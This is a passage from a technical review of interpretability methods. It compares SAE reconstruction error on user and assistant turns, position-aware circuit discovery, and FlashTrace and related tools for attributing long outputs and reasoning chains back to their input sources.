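The premise that reconstruction error adds up over positions applies to graphs with transcoders at every layer and a separate node for each position. In Der and colleagues' graphs, influence passes through at most four layers of features before reaching the output, so it has fewer chances to end at an error node. Everything the model computes between layers 6 and 11 is part of an edge, and that edge counts as explained if it starts at a feature. A transcoder graph would have to account for the MLP layers in between and would include error nodes for them.

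The study also grouped features by turn for all three types of SAE, including the per-token one, so it has no token-level graph for comparison. The two-turn conversations were not shortened versions of the six-turn ones, so the groups may differ in subject and style as well as length. The training figures imply an average of about 170 tokens per assistant turn. At that rate, a typical six-turn conversation is several hundred tokens long, far shorter than a long document.

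Reconstruction error can also depend on who wrote the text. The researchers trained SAEs on assistant turns alone and found that these SAEs reconstructed user turns poorly. They then trained SAEs on both kinds of turns and compared the normalized errors on 636,000 unseen turns.

| Layer | User turns, SAE trained on assistant turns | User turns, SAE trained on both | Assistant turns, SAE trained on assistant turns | Assistant turns, SAE trained on both |
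|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.5% | 16.7% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| 11 | 28.1% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 14.0% |
| 16 | 29.4% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| 21 | 27.2% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Training on both cut the error on user turns by more than half and didn't increase the error on assistant turns. This matters for long prompts because most of their text typically comes from users, documents or tools. If error grows when someone pastes in a long contract, the SAE may have been trained on too few contracts, so a study of prompt length needs to keep the kind of text constant.

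### What merging positions can lose

Research on circuits provides the clearest measurements of what merging can hide. A circuit is a small part of the model, made of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them, that is supposed to perform one task. Many automatic methods score each connection by adding its effects over all positions, then include it everywhere or nowhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show how this can go wrong with three connections at two positions:

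| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Connection A has by far the largest effects but ranks last. Removing it at both positions might leave the output unchanged, so the sum does reflect the net effect. But a reader who wants to know how the model works would miss the model's most active part.

To see how often positive and negative effects cancel, the researchers ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. One ranking added absolute effects over positions, and the other added signed effects within each sentence first. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. Using the same rule on different samples of sentences produced a difference of only 3.9%, so most of the disagreement comes from cancellation.

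Haklay and colleagues also compared the sum of absolute effects with the largest effect at any single position. The top 1% differed by 17.5% between the two measures, compared with 3.6% between samples. They say the sum overestimates connections that have small effects at many positions. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find a small circuit. But if the behaviour depends on contributions spread across many positions, those connections deserve their high rank, and the largest single effect underestimates them.

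They score every connection separately at each position, including those that carry information between positions through attention. To combine prompts of different lengths, they divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence, and add the scores within each span. For a connection between two spans, they sum the signed scores over all pairs of tokens, one from each span, and average the result over prompts. Effects can still cancel within a span, but no longer across the whole prompt.

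Haklay and colleagues tested this on three tasks with GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 others to evaluate it. They counted how often the circuit alone predicted the same next token as the full model. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", position-aware circuits did as well as ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its connections at every position.

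Span boundaries also matter. For the prompts about wars, both the human division and the best automatic one split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. A language model that divided the prompts without information about which tokens mattered put all four digits in one span, and the small circuits built from its spans performed worse. The last two digits decide which answers are valid, so merging them with the first two hides a distinction the task depends on. A conversation turn is much larger and probably hides many such distinctions.

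The method also requires every prompt in a dataset to contain the same spans in the same order. This works for sentences built from templates but not for most long documents.

### Explaining a span of output at once

Grouping can also help with long outputs, because explaining each token separately is slow. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) introduces FlashTrace, which attributes a whole span of output to earlier tokens in one pass. FlashTrace scores tokens and doesn't use features, so it shows where information came from but not what the model did with it.

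The saving comes from the linearity of attention once its weights are fixed. If three output tokens give a source token weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the source contributes the same vector v to each, multiplied by those weights. FlashTrace adds the weights first and multiplies v once by 0.6. It then adds up the three output tokens' own vectors to get Y, and scores the source's total contribution Z by

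score = max( 0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖ )

where ‖Y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of Y's entries. The score is high if Y would be much smaller without Z.

Adding outputs together can hide a source's contribution. Suppose two output tokens have one-dimensional values of 3 and −3, and a source adds 1 to each. The source scores 1 when measured against the first output alone. It scores 0 when measured against the sum of the two outputs, which is 0.

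For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. The input was only 100 tokens long, so this test shows an advantage for long outputs rather than long prompts.

### Intermediate text that absorbs the credit

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, attribution tends to stop at the reasoning. In one retrieval problem from Pan and colleagues, when the model answered directly, 19% of the credit reached the input, and 26% of the relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth by score. When it reasoned first, these figures fell to 7% and 9%.

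FlashTrace therefore repeats the attribution. The reasoning tokens become the new target, weighted by the credit they received, and the input's final score is

w = w₀ + ρ₀ · w₁ + ρ₀ · ρ₁ · w₂ + …

Here w₀, w₁ and so on are the input's scores in successive passes, and ρ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning tokens in each pass. If the first pass gives 20% to the input and 80% to the reasoning, and the second gives 50% to the input, the input's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The experiments stop after one repetition.

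The next table gives the fraction of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth, for Qwen-3 8B on 1,024-token prompts. In the first three tasks, the model looks up facts scattered through unrelated text. In the last two, it follows a chain of variables, each defined by the one before.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 facts | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Look up 4 facts | 0.41 | 0.33 |
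| Look up 8 facts | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Follow a chain of 4 steps | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Follow a chain of 10 steps | 0.51 | 0.17 |

FlashTrace is much better at following chains. On the lookup tasks, it does far worse with eight relevant passages than with two, which suggests that it handles diffuse contributions poorly. The top tenth holds only 102 tokens, and eight passages may contain more, but this limit can hardly explain a score as low as 0.08.

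The repetition itself seems to add little. On multi-step questions, Pan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring input tokens first and measured how much of the response's probability remained, so lower is better. This averaged 0.127 without repetition and 0.128 with it. A second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205, although they describe the gain as significant. Tracing every reasoning token separately reached 0.116 on the first measure but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72, so grouping the tokens lost some accuracy.

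Following only a few steps may miss evidence that travels along many weak routes. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that relies on an officer's cap in a photograph. Among 176 patches of the image, the cap ranked 164th by its direct effect on the answer, 51st when they followed the strongest path through the model's written reasoning, and 2nd when they added up all paths. They use almost the same matrix formula as the influence calculation in attribution graphs, with an extra factor that sets the weight of longer paths.

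On MMStar, a set of questions about images, their method lowered the deletion measure from FlashTrace's 0.204 to 0.180. The method also corrects for a bias toward text over images, so adding up paths doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Repeated attribution helps much more when the task is to find the original source of a claim. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements in conversations between users and AI agents back through earlier turns. In one example, an airline's assistant promised a full refund from travel insurance. A single pass pointed to the message that confirmed the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Repeated passes also reached the turn in which the user had given a health reason for cancelling. In simulated airline and shop conversations, repeated passes with the two best scoring methods raised the average share of original sources found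 from 18% to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, so these figures measure agreement with an annotation rather than with what happened inside the model.

The repetition has to achieve different things in the two studies. Pan and colleagues discard the scores of reasoning tokens when they evaluate a ranking, so a small amount of credit that reaches the input directly may be enough to rank the input tokens correctly. In Tokengeist, a source that no path reaches counts as missed.

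Tang and colleagues score a turn by its highest-scoring sentence and follow at most three turns at each step. This works well for claims with a clear source, such as a booking number or a date, but underrates influence spread over many sentences. A turn with twenty sentences at 0.02 each scores 0.02 and ranks below a turn with one sentence at 0.05, even though the first turn's sentences add up to 0.40.
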